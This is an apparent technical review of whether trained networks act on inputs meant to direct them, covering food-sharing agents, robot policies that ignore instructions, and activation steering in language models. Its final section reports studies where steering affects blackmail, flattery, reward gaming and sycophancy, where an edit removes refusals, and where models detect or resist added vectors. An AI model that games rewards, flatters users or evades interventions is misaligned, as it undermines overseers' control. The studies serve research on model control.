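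The simplest environment imitates studies in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to the Partner, which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy falls to Low with probability 0.1 per step, and only food restores it. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps. The Possessor's drive is about 0.05 when its own energy is High and 3.0 when it is Low, and its reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next.

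The experiment has four conditions. In "none", the Partner's state is neither an input nor part of the drive. In the "cognitive" condition, the Possessor's network receives the Partner's state as an input. In the "affective" condition the network doesn't receive it, but the drive includes it:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

The papers describe coupling as joining the two agents' internal states, but in this formula the Partner's state enters through the reward. The cognitive condition therefore corresponds to hunger as an input only, and the "full" condition to hunger as both an input and a reward.

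Across 20 training runs per condition, agents that only observed the Partner rarely passed food, and their episodes did not get longer with training. With coupling, episodes became long, up to a limit of 2,000 steps. Affective agents passed food often and fairly indiscriminately, while full agents passed it more selectively, when the Partner was Low. An affective agent has no input for the Partner's current state, so its food passing is an absorbed effect of the reward. The full agent has learned to use that input because doing so now helps it earn reward.

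The same pattern appeared in two larger environments. The first is a row of five squares, where the Possessor has to fetch food at one end and carry it to the Partner at the other. Each agent's energy is continuous, falling by 0.003 per step and rising by 0.1 with food, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* also ran this environment with the Partner's energy hidden. The Possessor saw only the Partner's "expression", five numbers that a fixed random network computed from the Partner's energy. Because both agents shared that network, the Possessor could train a decoder on its own expressions and apply it to the Partner's. The results are average survival times for the pair:

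| What the Possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observation only, decoded state | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
| Coupling and raw expression | 2625 ± 499 | 1125 ± 802 |
| Coupling and decoded state | 2812 ± 368 | 1182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at an energy of 0 and never gets food reaches −1 after about 333 steps. The observation-only figures are all close to this, which suggests that those Possessors let the Partner starve. With the untrained decoder, the pair survived far longer than with observation alone, which is puzzling because that decoder couples the Possessor to a more or less arbitrary function of the Partner's state. The paper suggests that continuous energy levels may be responsible but leaves the question open.

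The second environment is an open field where both agents can move, eat and share. Here, too, agents learned to help only when coupling was present. This is more surprising than the food-sharing result, because the field gives even a selfish agent a reason to keep its partner alive. Each agent has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that immobilises it until the other brings food. But accidents are about 2,000 steps apart on average, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a benefit 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value. The selfish reason was probably too weak to affect what the agents learned.

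The Partner's state may matter slightly in the first environment too, since the Partner's starvation ends the episode for both agents. But an early end doesn't reduce the reward of a Possessor that always eats, because it stays High, and an agent whose drive doesn't change earns a reward of 0 at every step.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, removes the issue by letting the actor's episode continue after the partner dies. The study uses a hand-written planner instead of a trained network. With access to the partner's state but no coupling, the planner never helped; with coupling, it helped every time in the main runs. It stopped helping when Sanyal cut the coupling or fed the coupling an incorrect partner signal. At higher energy costs, no coupling strength that Sanyal tried saved the partner within the time limit. As Sanyal points out, the partner's state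 has no path to affect the uncoupled planner's score, so the planner's failure to help is built in. The study confirms the reasoning from the graph but provides no evidence about what training does.

The real evidence therefore comes from the trained agents, and it fits the argument well. However, it comes from small networks with a single coupling weight, and it concerns how often agents passed food. A swap test on the observation-only networks would show directly whether the Partner's state influenced their actions at all.

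### Why a trained network may use the input anyway

Networks start with random weights, so an untrained network already reacts to hunger in some arbitrary way. If hunger is irrelevant to the task, this reaction makes the robot's choices slightly worse, and training should gradually remove it, though that can take a long time. Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added inputs of pure random noise to simulated walking tasks. On a humanoid body with 376 real inputs, they added more than 3,000 noise inputs, so that noise made up 90% of the total. Two standard algorithms then failed to learn a decent policy within a million steps. A variant that kept pruning and regrowing connections in its first layer did about as well as the standard algorithms did without any noise. A single hunger variable would interfere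 much less, but the result shows that a network may still react to an input after training even if the input is useless.

Redundant motives are a harder case for the argument, because there the reaction need not cost anything. Suppose a very simple network scores charging as

w₁(h − 0.5) + w₂(0.5 − e)

Since h = 1 − e, the two brackets are always equal, and every update changes both weights by the same amount. If both weights start at zero, they end up equal, so half of the robot's response to its battery comes through hunger, even though the best policy could ignore h. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, makes this split more stable. Two weights of 1 have a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, while a single weight of 2 produces the same response with a penalty of 2² = 4.

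The conclusion does not follow from the second premise when the motive is redundant. Hunger adds nothing for a network that already makes full use of e, but no network does so early in training. For a while, relying on either reading improves the objective, so the weights on both grow, and nothing later pushes the weight on hunger back down. The argument is sound for a motive that is irrelevant to the task. For a redundant one, it shows only that training won't add reliance on hunger once the network has learned to make full use of the other inputs, so the final reliance on hunger depends largely on the order in which the network learns things.

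Pretraining changes that order. A network that learned to act on hunger in a task where hunger was the only gauge may keep doing so in a new task where e is visible, since doing so is harmless there. A network that first learned to read the camera image may never learn to use hunger. Designers can also choose the order deliberately. Xu and colleagues first train the part of the policy that acts on images alone, then freeze it and add new layers that receive the instruction, so the only remaining way to reduce the loss is to use the instruction. *APT* (2026) likewise attributes the neglect of instructions to training a randomly initialised action module jointly with the rest, and uses a two-stage procedure to counter it. Applied to hunger, this approach could ensure that the policy uses the 0.29 bits that the charge light leaves over, but it can't create a use for hunger where H(m | o) is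 zero.

Another remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective. This takes the first premise at its word: if reliance on hunger improves the objective, training will produce it. Lian and colleagues add a term that favours actions which make the instruction easier to guess:

log p(m | a, o) − log p(m | o)

Here m is the instruction, or in our case the motive. Averaged over situations, this quantity is the conditional mutual information, so H(m | o) caps it as well. If the scene fully reveals hunger, the extra term provides no incentive. When the term does have an effect, it can reward behavior that reveals the motive without serving it. For example, a robot that twitches one wheel whenever it is hungry makes its hunger easy to guess, but may still never drive to the charger.

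Some auxiliary losses keep the motive represented in the network without affecting behaviour. In Yoshida and Man's agents, the policy and the value function share most of their layers, and the value function learns to predict future reward. If a robot is penalised for hunger, its current hunger helps predict that reward. The shared layers may therefore carry a clear hunger signal even when the part of the network that selects actions does not use it. An engineer who found the signal could easily mistake it for a motive that influences the robot's actions.

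The most direct fix is for the designer to set h at random in some training episodes, regardless of the battery level, and reward the robot for acting on the assigned value. Then e no longer determines h, H(m | o) rises, and a policy that reads only e loses reward. The robot will collect fewer apples, because it will sometimes have to interrupt its work to charge a full battery.

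## What trained networks do with inputs meant to direct them

Written instructions to robots are the best-measured case of an input meant to direct a trained network. A typical robot policy that takes written instructions joins a vision-language model, already trained on large collections of images and text, to a module that outputs arm movements. Engineers then train it to copy recordings of a person operating the robot. The network receives the instruction, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", along with the camera images and the robot's joint positions, much as the orchard robot's network receives hunger along with the camera image.

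Operators usually record one task many times in the same scene. As Lian and colleagues point out, when a cabinet is in view, the instruction is then almost always "open the cabinet". The network can therefore copy the recordings just as well without the instruction.

### A new request in a familiar scene

*Encoded but Not in Control* applies what amounts to a swap test to four such policies. The simulated part uses LIBERO-Object, one suite of a common benchmark for robot arms. Each of its ten scenes contains six objects, and the scene's original instruction always names the same one. The experimenters kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and asked for one of the other five objects. All of these were visible, within reach and present somewhere in the training data. They also tested two of the policies on a real arm in six scenes. The figures are percentages of trials:

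| Policy | Went for the requested object | Completed the request | Went for the old target | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, real arm | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, real arm | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

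With the original instructions, all four policies complete at least 98% of the simulated tasks, so an ordinary benchmark score does not reveal the problem. The policies keep their motor skills when the instruction changes. Asked for the milk, the robot usually picks up the ketchup and delivers it to the basket. In the terms used for hunger, the scene has replaced the instruction. FastWAM and LingBot-VA were also trained to predict how the scene will change, but this did not prevent the failure.

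Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, ran the opposite experiment, holding the instruction fixed and changing the image. They trained a policy on short movements such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. With the matching image, the arm moved in the instructed direction in 98 of 100 cases. This fell to 63 with no image and 66 with a different image from the same scene. With an image from a recording of the opposite movement, it fell to 35, below the 50 expected by chance, so the image was biasing the arm against the instructed direction.

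### Sensitive to the text, but not to the request

These networks do process the instruction to some extent. Another experiment in *Encoded but Not in Control* replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, like "The purple volcano is resting next to the lamp", and counted how often the robot still completed the original task. On LIBERO-Object, success fell from 98% to 65% for π0.5, from nearly 100% to 49% for LingBot-VA, and from 100% to 87% for FastWAM.

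A nonsense sentence disrupts the policy, while a sensible request for another object mostly leaves it doing its usual task. A hunger input h would show the same pattern if moving it between 0 and 1 changed nothing but setting it to 40 made the robot drive in circles. An engineer who only checked whether disturbing the input affects performance would wrongly conclude that it works.

Random sentences lowered success far more in a different suite, LIBERO-Goal, to between 4% and 12%. Replacing only the nouns left success between 49% and 82%. The drop may be smaller partly because the list of words to replace omits "stove", so an instruction like "turn on the stove" would stay intact.

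The linear readouts mentioned earlier, also called probes, identified the requested object almost perfectly in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. But the probes read the activity at the positions of the instruction's own words, where the object's name went in, so they show only that the name survives there, not that it influences the part of the network that chooses the movement. A successful probe near the input would show even less for hunger, which is a single number.

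Measures of a network's attention to an input are also a poor guide to how much that input affects its performance. By the paper's measure, instruction words account for 26–28% of what reaches π0.5's action module on LIBERO but only about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. Yet giving the policy a random sentence reduces its successes by about a third on both LIBERO-Object and RoboTwin's standard setting.

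The paper's comparison of networks before and after fine-tuning on robot data is more suggestive. Before fine-tuning, the internal representations of instructions grouped mainly by requested object. Afterwards, the requested object could still be recovered from them, but the scene explained more of the variation and the object less. This would fit a network that learns to use the text as another cue to which scene it is in. The paper does not claim that the shift causes the failure, and its experiments do not test whether it does.

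### How much the instruction adds to the scene

Lian and colleagues measured how much instructions help a policy by training one with the instruction hidden throughout. On LIBERO-Object, this policy succeeded in 99.6% of trials, compared with 98.8% for a policy trained with instructions, so the instruction appears to add nothing there. The instruction clearly matters on LIBERO-Goal, where a single scene goes with ten different tasks and success was 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them.

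Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, used this contrast to test when a policy follows a changed instruction. They ran 21,350 episodes with the policy OpenVLA-OFT and another 5,400 with π0.5. In some episodes they kept the starting scene but replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible there. They also degraded the wording in steps, down to gibberish and an empty string. They checked the simulator's success conditions for every task in the suite to see which one the robot had completed. In a third suite, LIBERO-Spatial, all tasks share one goal and differ only in where the objects start, so the instruction again adds no information.

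| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal suite: completes the swapped-in task | 97% | 97% |
| Object suite: completes the swapped-in task | 0–1% | 28% |
| Object suite: completes the scene's usual task instead | 97–100% | 30% |
| Object suite: succeeds with unreadable instructions | 97–100% | 62–72% |
| Spatial suite: succeeds with unreadable instructions | 61–64% | 76–79% |

In the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT followed instructions less reliably as the wording got worse. It completed the requested task in 74% of episodes when only the content words remained and in 67% when words were missing at random. When the instruction was gibberish, it carried out a default task, such as turning on the stove, regardless of the original request.

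Each suite had its own policy in these results, so the difference might have come from the weights rather than the scenes. But a single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all the suites followed 98% of swapped instructions in the Goal scene and none in the Object scenes. A policy can therefore respond to an input in one situation and bypass it in another with the same weights, like the robot that responds to hunger in three storage rooms but not in a fourth.

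The two policy families differ most in the Object suite, where OpenVLA-OFT has bypassed the instruction and π0.5 still relies on it to some extent. When the scene and the instruction call for different tasks, π0.5 completes neither in 42% of episodes. Both families succeed about 98% of the time on the unmodified tasks, so ordinary performance does not distinguish them. Fisher and colleagues describe this situation, in which equally accurate models rely on a variable to very different degrees. Partial reliance is not obviously safer than none. A robot that relies partly on hunger and partly on its energy reading might neither pick apples nor reach the charger if the two conflicted.

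Estimates vary for how often the π0.5 policy completes the request when the instruction names another object in a LIBERO-Object scene. Xie and Alanwar report success in 28% of episodes, *Encoded but Not in Control* reports 11.5%, and *APT* reports 1%. The studies used different test protocols and possibly different fine-tuned versions, and none of them explains the gap, but in all three the request usually fails. The two that also tested unreadable text found similar success rates with it, 65% and 62–72%.

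### A redundant input that training never picked up

Policies use the instruction more when it adds more information, but three suites are too few to show that one causes the other. Xie and Alanwar therefore tried to make a policy ignore its instruction. They painted a small coloured square in the corner of every training image from the Goal suite, where the instruction is essential. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour, so the image alone now identified the task perfectly. They also trained a control policy on the same recordings without the squares.

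The policy trained with squares kept using the instruction, so redundancy alone was not enough to make it stop. When the square indicated one task and the instruction another, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the control. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy completed the task indicated by the square in only 7–8% of episodes, so it had apparently not learned to use the square.

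Their explanation is that the network could already read instructions before fine-tuning began, so the text soon accounted for the recorded movements and left little error for the square to reduce. In LIBERO-Object, the layout predicts the task, and the network's vision component could already represent layouts. On this account, when two inputs are each sufficient, training tends to settle on the one the network can use first. With the squares in place, H(m | o) was zero, yet the policy still depended on the instruction, which is good evidence against reading the information bound as a prediction about which input a network will use. The experiment was limited to one kind of square and one control, and the fine-tuning lasted only about 15,000 steps and used a low-rank method, which restricts how far the weights can move.

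This supports the earlier argument that a network's reliance on a hunger signal depends on the order in which it learns things. If an engineer adds the signal to a robot that already manages its battery well, the signal is like the coloured square, and training may never connect it to anything.

### Three remedies

Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more recordings that pair one scene with several tasks, because a policy then has to use the instruction. Much existing data lacks that variety, so researchers have also looked for ways to change the training.

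LangForce, the method of Lian and colleagues, gives the policy an extra reward for using the instruction. It adds 64 learnable slots to the vision-language model's input and passes only their contents to the action module. Each item in the input can draw only on items before it, so slots placed between the image and the instruction depend on the image alone, while slots placed after both can use both. LangForce trains the policy with both orderings. The extra reward is the log-ratio term described earlier, which favours slot contents that make the instruction easier to guess. When the robot runs, it uses only the ordering that puts the slots after the instruction.

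On four simulated tasks that looked quite different from the training recordings, LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding only the slots raised it to 57.5%. In a real test with four vegetables, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the baseline in 71.

It is less clear that the gain comes from the mechanism the paper proposes. As written, the log-ratio term uses the ordering in which the slots are computed from the image alone. Such slots can't contain information about the instruction that the image lacks, so the term can't directly reward movements that reveal the instruction. It may help in another way, such as by maintaining the language model's ability to predict sentences.

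APT first trains the action module on images and movements without instructions, keeping the vision-language model frozen. It then inserts a new layer after each existing one, adds the instructions and trains the whole network. Learned gates control how strongly the vision-language model's features enter the action module. APT keeps training the image-based part in this second stage, whereas Xu and colleagues freeze it. On a simulated pick-and-place benchmark, adding the first stage raised success with unfamiliar objects from 56% to 84%. On a real arm, the full method succeeded in 17 of 20 trials with unfamiliar objects, compared with 11 of 20 for π0.5.

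The same paper reports results on LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO. One of its tests replaces the object named in the instruction with another object from the same scene, which creates a task that training never included. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LangForce | 48 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| APT | 62 | 17 | 20 | 12 |

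Both remedies help, but except in the Spatial suite, most requests still fail. In the Goal suite, π0.5 followed 97% of swapped instructions when each came from another task it had trained on, but none when the instruction described a new task. This suggests that it had learned the instructions as ten labels and could not combine their words in new ways. A policy that responds correctly to the hunger levels it met in training could similarly fail at a new level.

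Forcing a network to use one input can also weaken its use of others. One LIBERO-PRO test swaps the positions of objects but keeps the instruction unchanged. LangForce did worse than π0.5 on this test, scoring 4% against 38% in the Goal suite. The *APT* paper suggests that LangForce had come to rely too heavily on the text, though it doesn't test this explanation.

In LA4VLA, Lin and colleagues train a robot policy on instructions before adding images. They cut 9,560 recordings into short segments and had a vision-language model describe the movement in each. Human annotators checked the descriptions and kept 33,116 segments. In the first stage, the policy learns to produce each movement from its description and the robot's joint positions, without images. Fine-tuning on complete tasks then adds the images.

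The extra segments might help even with their images left in, so Lin and colleagues also pretrained a policy on that version. They tested each policy on a real arm with three tasks: pressing one of four buttons, putting a book in one of three places on a shelf, and putting a drink in one of nine squares. Each task's starting scene was the same for every target, so only the instruction revealed the target. Average success was 38.3% without pretraining, 48.3% after pretraining on segments with images, 81.7% on segments without images, and 83.3% on a mix of both. Each average rests on 60 trials, and the success rates don't distinguish choosing the wrong button from missing the right one.

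After the first stage, the arm moved in the instructed direction in 99% of cases, and it still did so in 95% of cases when the joint positions came from a recording of the opposite movement. Both tests hid the images and took place before fine-tuning, so they do not show whether the finished policy still has the weakness that motivated the method, which is that a conflicting image can override the instruction.

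LA4VLA hides the image first and APT hides the instruction first, yet both orders help. The experiment with coloured squares favours LA4VLA's order, because that order gives the instruction a head start. APT's order can work because once the action module has learned what it can from images, only the instruction can improve it further. Neither study compares the two orders directly.

### Is an instruction like a motive variable?

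The robot studies establish that a network can perform almost perfectly, contain a readable copy of the input meant to direct it, and still act on something else. This finding applies to hunger as well as to language, because the designer expects a hunger signal, like a robot's instruction, to select between actions that are all possible in the current situation. Both inputs can be redundant in training, and both are connected to action only if training creates the connection.

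The percentages may not carry over to the orchard robot. Hunger should be easier to use than an instruction, because it arrives as a single number with a fixed meaning, whereas a network has to match the word "milk" to a carton in the image. The training also differs. These policies learned by copying recordings, and in LIBERO-Object a policy that ignored the instruction did no worse as a result. The orchard robot learns from reward, and if hunger is its only gauge, it gets fewer apples when it ignores it.

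Other differences make hunger easier to bypass than an instruction. Hunger depends on what the robot has just been doing, so a network with some memory can estimate it from the distance driven since the last charge, even without an energy reading. The robot's earlier behaviour reveals nothing about an instruction, which comes from outside and usually stays fixed for a whole task. Vision-language models are also pretrained on large amounts of human writing, which prepares them for instructions, while no comparable pretraining prepares a network for a hunger input.

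The correct response is also easier to define for an instruction. If someone asks for the milk, picking up the ketchup is wrong. At h = 0.6, it may be reasonable either to recharge or to pick one more tree, so the test's designer has to specify which counts as correct.

### Preference weights, target returns and drive levels

Some learning agents take inputs that are closer to motives than instructions are. A *preference weight* sets how much one goal matters relative to another, a *target return* sets how much total reward to aim for, and a *drive level* represents an internal need such as hunger. None of the robot studies above varies any of these, and Yoshida and Man's food-sharing experiments did not include a swap test on the partner's need. Without direct evidence from either set of experiments, the findings about instructions can be extended to these inputs only by argument.

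For preference weights, the argument is fairly encouraging. Suppose the orchard robot's reward is

r = w × apples − (1 − w) × noise

and its network receives w. A fast route yields 10 apples and 10 units of noise, and a slow one yields 6 apples and no noise. At w = 0.9, the fast route earns 8 and the slow one 5.4. At w = 0.3, they earn −4 and 1.8. If the designer picks one of these weights at random for each shift, a robot that uses w averages 4.9. The best it can do without w is to take the slow route every time, which averages 3.6. Nothing else reveals the weight, so the input is material, as the instruction is in LIBERO-Goal. But if the designer always chooses the low weight at night, the darkness in the camera image reveals it. The robot can then take the slow route whenever it is dark, and an operator who changes w at noon may see no effect.

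A target return can become redundant more easily. An agent can be trained to follow one by copying past behaviour, with each recording labelled by the return it achieved. If recordings from full orchards have high labels and those from sparse orchards have low ones, the agent can infer the label from the trees. It may then harvest at full speed in a full orchard even when the operator asks for only two apples. Failing to collect 50 apples from an orchard that has 20 would not count as a bypass, because no policy could meet that request.

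Drive levels are the hardest of these inputs to vary independently, because the agent's own actions change them. A designer can draw a preference weight at random without changing the robot's battery level. Starting training episodes at many different battery levels does not make hunger vary independently if the network can also see the energy reading, so the designer has to set the hunger input h separately from the battery, as described earlier.

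## Motive signals added to a network's internal activations

A hunger input affects behaviour only if training connects it to action. A designer can skip that step by adding the signal to the internal activations of a trained network, along a direction that already influences its behaviour. Researchers have studied this variant of the network input mostly in language models, where they call it activation steering.

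### How activation steering works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. These numbers are its activations. Each layer reads the list and adds something to it, and the final version determines which token comes next. Activation steering changes the list partway through:

x′ = x + kv

Here x is the list of activations, v is a fixed list of the same length (the steering vector), and k sets the strength. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes three steps: choose a concept, compute its vector, and add that vector at chosen layers while the model generates text. A common way to compute v is to run the model on texts with and without the concept, then subtract the average activations for the texts without it from the average for the texts with it. If the list had only two numbers, with averages of (2,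 1) for angry texts and (0.5, 1) for the others, v would be (1.5, 0).

For the orchard robot, the designer could find a direction v by comparing the network's activations just before the robot drives to the charger with those at other times. The designer could then add hv to the activations at every step, where h is the hunger level. High hunger would push the robot towards charging without further training. h is still a motive variable because designed code sets it, even though v comes from the network.

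### Emotion directions in language models

The most detailed evidence that such directions affect behaviour comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed patterns that dominate emotionally neutral text.

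Sofroniew and colleagues tested for a causal effect by asking the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turning its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then added an emotion vector while the model read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, 212 points turn an even choice into a 77% preference. Across the 35 vectors they tested, those whose natural activation better predicted the model's preferences also tended to have larger effects when added (r = 0.85). They also report effects on how often the model attempts blackmail, flatters users or games its reward. They stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

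Smaller models give similar results. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found shifts in the expected direction in all nine models tested, although its main table reports changes in internal activation, which are weaker evidence than changes in behaviour. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three blind raters agreed that steering between joy and anger shifted the tone as intended. But steering towards anger mostly produced garbled profanity, so a direction can cause the intended change in tone and still be a poor way to control the output.

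These experiments change the signal in a network that has already been trained, as a swap test does, so they don't show whether the effect would persist through training with the signal on.

### How training offsets a constant signal

Suppose a network's output is w + c, where w is a trainable weight and c is a constant signal, and the training target is 1. The squared error is

(w + c − 1)²

and gradient updates move w until w + c = 1. With c = 0.8, w settles at 0.2. If an engineer then removes c, the output drops to 0.2, whereas a network trained without c would output 1. The same arithmetic applies to a bias that fixed code adds to a network's output.

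If the designer added c to raise the output, training has offset it, because the output ends up at 1 with or without the signal. A swap test on the finished network would not reveal this, since changing c still moves the output by the full amount. Training has also absorbed an effect of c with the opposite sign, so the weight is lower than it would have been without the signal.

A real network can also change how strongly its later layers respond to the signal. Suppose the output is w + gc, where g is a second trainable weight, and w and g are both 1 before the designer adds c = 0.8. Gradient updates then lower w to about 0.51 and g to about 0.61. This returns the output to 1, but changing c now affects the output only about 61% as much as it did before.

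*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that a steering vector for refusal had less effect on a model trained with that vector switched on. Recomputing the vector from the trained model restored only part of the effect, so a shift in the direction that encodes refusal does not fully explain the weakening. The paper considers it plausible that the model learned to bypass the intervention, but does not trace how.

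Training could cancel a steering vector with a very small weight change. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on image generators, points out that a rank-1 update, the simplest kind of change to a weight matrix, adds one fixed direction to the layer's output, with a strength that depends on the input. Training could therefore learn an update that points opposite to the steering vector.

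### Preventative steering

Chen and co-authors used this kind of offsetting in their 2025 paper on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (stating made-up facts). Fine-tuning on flawed data can give a model such a trait. Preventative steering counters this by adding the trait's vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards.

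Suppose the trait has strength w, which starts at 0.2, and the training data exhibit the trait at a strength of 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raises w to 1. If engineers add a signal c = 0.8 during training, the output matches the data from the start, so w stays at 0.2, and the trait has that strength once they remove c. With c = 0.4, w rises to 0.6, and with c above 0.8, w falls below 0.2.

Two explanations of the vector's effect seem to conflict. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the vector relieves the model of the need to shift towards the trait. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) write in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that it forces the weights to shift away from the trait to compensate. The example reconciles the two, because either can happen in it, depending on the data and the size of the signal.

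In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught a model with 7 billion parameters 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Its accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level and left accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the vector after training instead reduced accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering also preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The 14-point loss on the new facts may mean that the vector helped the model produce unfamiliar statements during training, so the weights learned to do this less well.

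On harmless data, where the trait needed no prevention, the method lowered sycophancy and hallucination from their ordinary levels to about zero, as expected from the arithmetic when the signal is stronger than needed.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found much less complete suppression in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that exhibit a trait, which raised trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The table gives the scores after preventative steering at the highest strength they tried. For the hallucination runs, the last column gives the share of harmful HarmBench requests that the model complied with, first without steering and then with it.

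| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Tang and colleagues added the vector at a single layer, while Chen and Arditi added it at all layers, which may explain the weaker suppression. The training data also differed.

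The side effect on refusals was larger than the effect on hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had reduced refusals and that steering counteracted this. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction varied across safety tests. On Llama, for instance, compliance with HarmBench requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. MMLU scores barely moved in any of these runs, so they would not have revealed the changes. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise.

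How well preventative steering works also depends on the kind of training. Kaczér and colleagues found that adding an "evil" vector worked very well when models learned by copying examples, but could stop them from learning the task in reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that the model learns from its own attempts there, and if the added vector spoils those attempts, few of them receive any reward.

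Removing the signal may also leave the trait available in some situations. In the example, restoring c to a network with w = 0.2 returns the trait to 1. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a related problem with inoculation prompting, which uses an instruction instead of a vector. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code under the instruction that it was a malicious assistant, it could still misbehave under harmless instructions, such as one to be honest. Vectors would need to be tested for this problem before they could be considered safer.

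### Restoring a behaviour while the edit stays in place

Engineers can also build steering into the weights. To suppress refusals, they find the activation direction that produces them and edit the weights so that no layer writes along it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, made this edit to five models and then fine-tuned them on ordinary data. The edit cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Fine-tuning on a set of example answers, of which only about 0.1% were refusals, raised the rate to 61%. The same fine-tuning barely changed the refusal rate of unedited models.

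Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run. The models had recovered their refusals by some other pathway, which Glass and colleagues did not trace. An engineer who checked only the weights would find the edit intact and wrongly conclude that it still worked.

A second edit, which shortened answers, mostly survived the same fine-tuning in three of the five models. Both edits survived a round of reinforcement learning from human feedback, after which the refusal rate was 7%. Glass and colleagues conclude that steering degrades where training opposes it. This fits their results, but they did not vary the share of opposing examples, and the two kinds of training used different data.

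### Signals that vary

Hunger changes as the robot works, so a constant correction can't cancel it. Suppose the added signal m is 0 half the time and 0.8 the other half, and the target is still 1. If nothing tells the network which value applies, the best it can do is w = 0.6, which gives outputs of 0.6 and 1.4. If it also sees a cue z, it can learn a different correction for each value of z:

w(z) = 1 − E[m | z]

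where E[m | z] is the average of m when the cue is z. The squared error that remains is the average variance of m given z. A cue that is right 95% of the time reduces it from 0.16 to about 0.03. So training can remove the predictable part of the signal, and the unpredictable part still gets through.

For the orchard robot, the energy reading e predicts hunger perfectly, so a network that receives e can learn to cancel hv completely. Training pushes it to do so only if the signal reduces reward. A push towards the charger at the right moment increases reward, so training does not push the network to remove it.

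Later layers may also detect the signal in the activations themselves. This is easier when the signal is large compared with the normal spread of activations along the same direction. If the activations usually vary by about 1, an added 0.2 is hard to detect and an added 5 is easy.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven language models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training, up from 7.9% before training, with no false alarms on unmodified text. In another model, Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 94% at a strength of 2. It almost never detected vectors of the same length that pointed in very different directions from those in its training.

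Detecting the added vectors did not help the models resist them. When the researchers added vectors that favoured wrong answers to factual questions, the trained models gave those wrong answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. Part of the gap arises because strong steering made the original models produce gibberish, which did not count as the intended wrong answer. The result is less surprising because the training rewarded models for reporting a vector but never for answering correctly despite one. A network can therefore have the information it needs to offset a signal without using that information to offset it.

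### Recovery within a single answer

A language model can partly recover from steering while it writes an answer, even though its weights do not change. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic topics while adding a vector for something unrelated to their activations. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered a probability question by describing body positions, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation, all while the vector remained active.

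The researchers chose the steering strength so that first attempts would average about 30 points out of 100 for relevance. Another language model split each answer wherever the text explicitly started over, and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of all answers, and started over and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models did both in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of the models started over in 7,892 trials. The measure misses any recovery a model makes without explicitly starting over.

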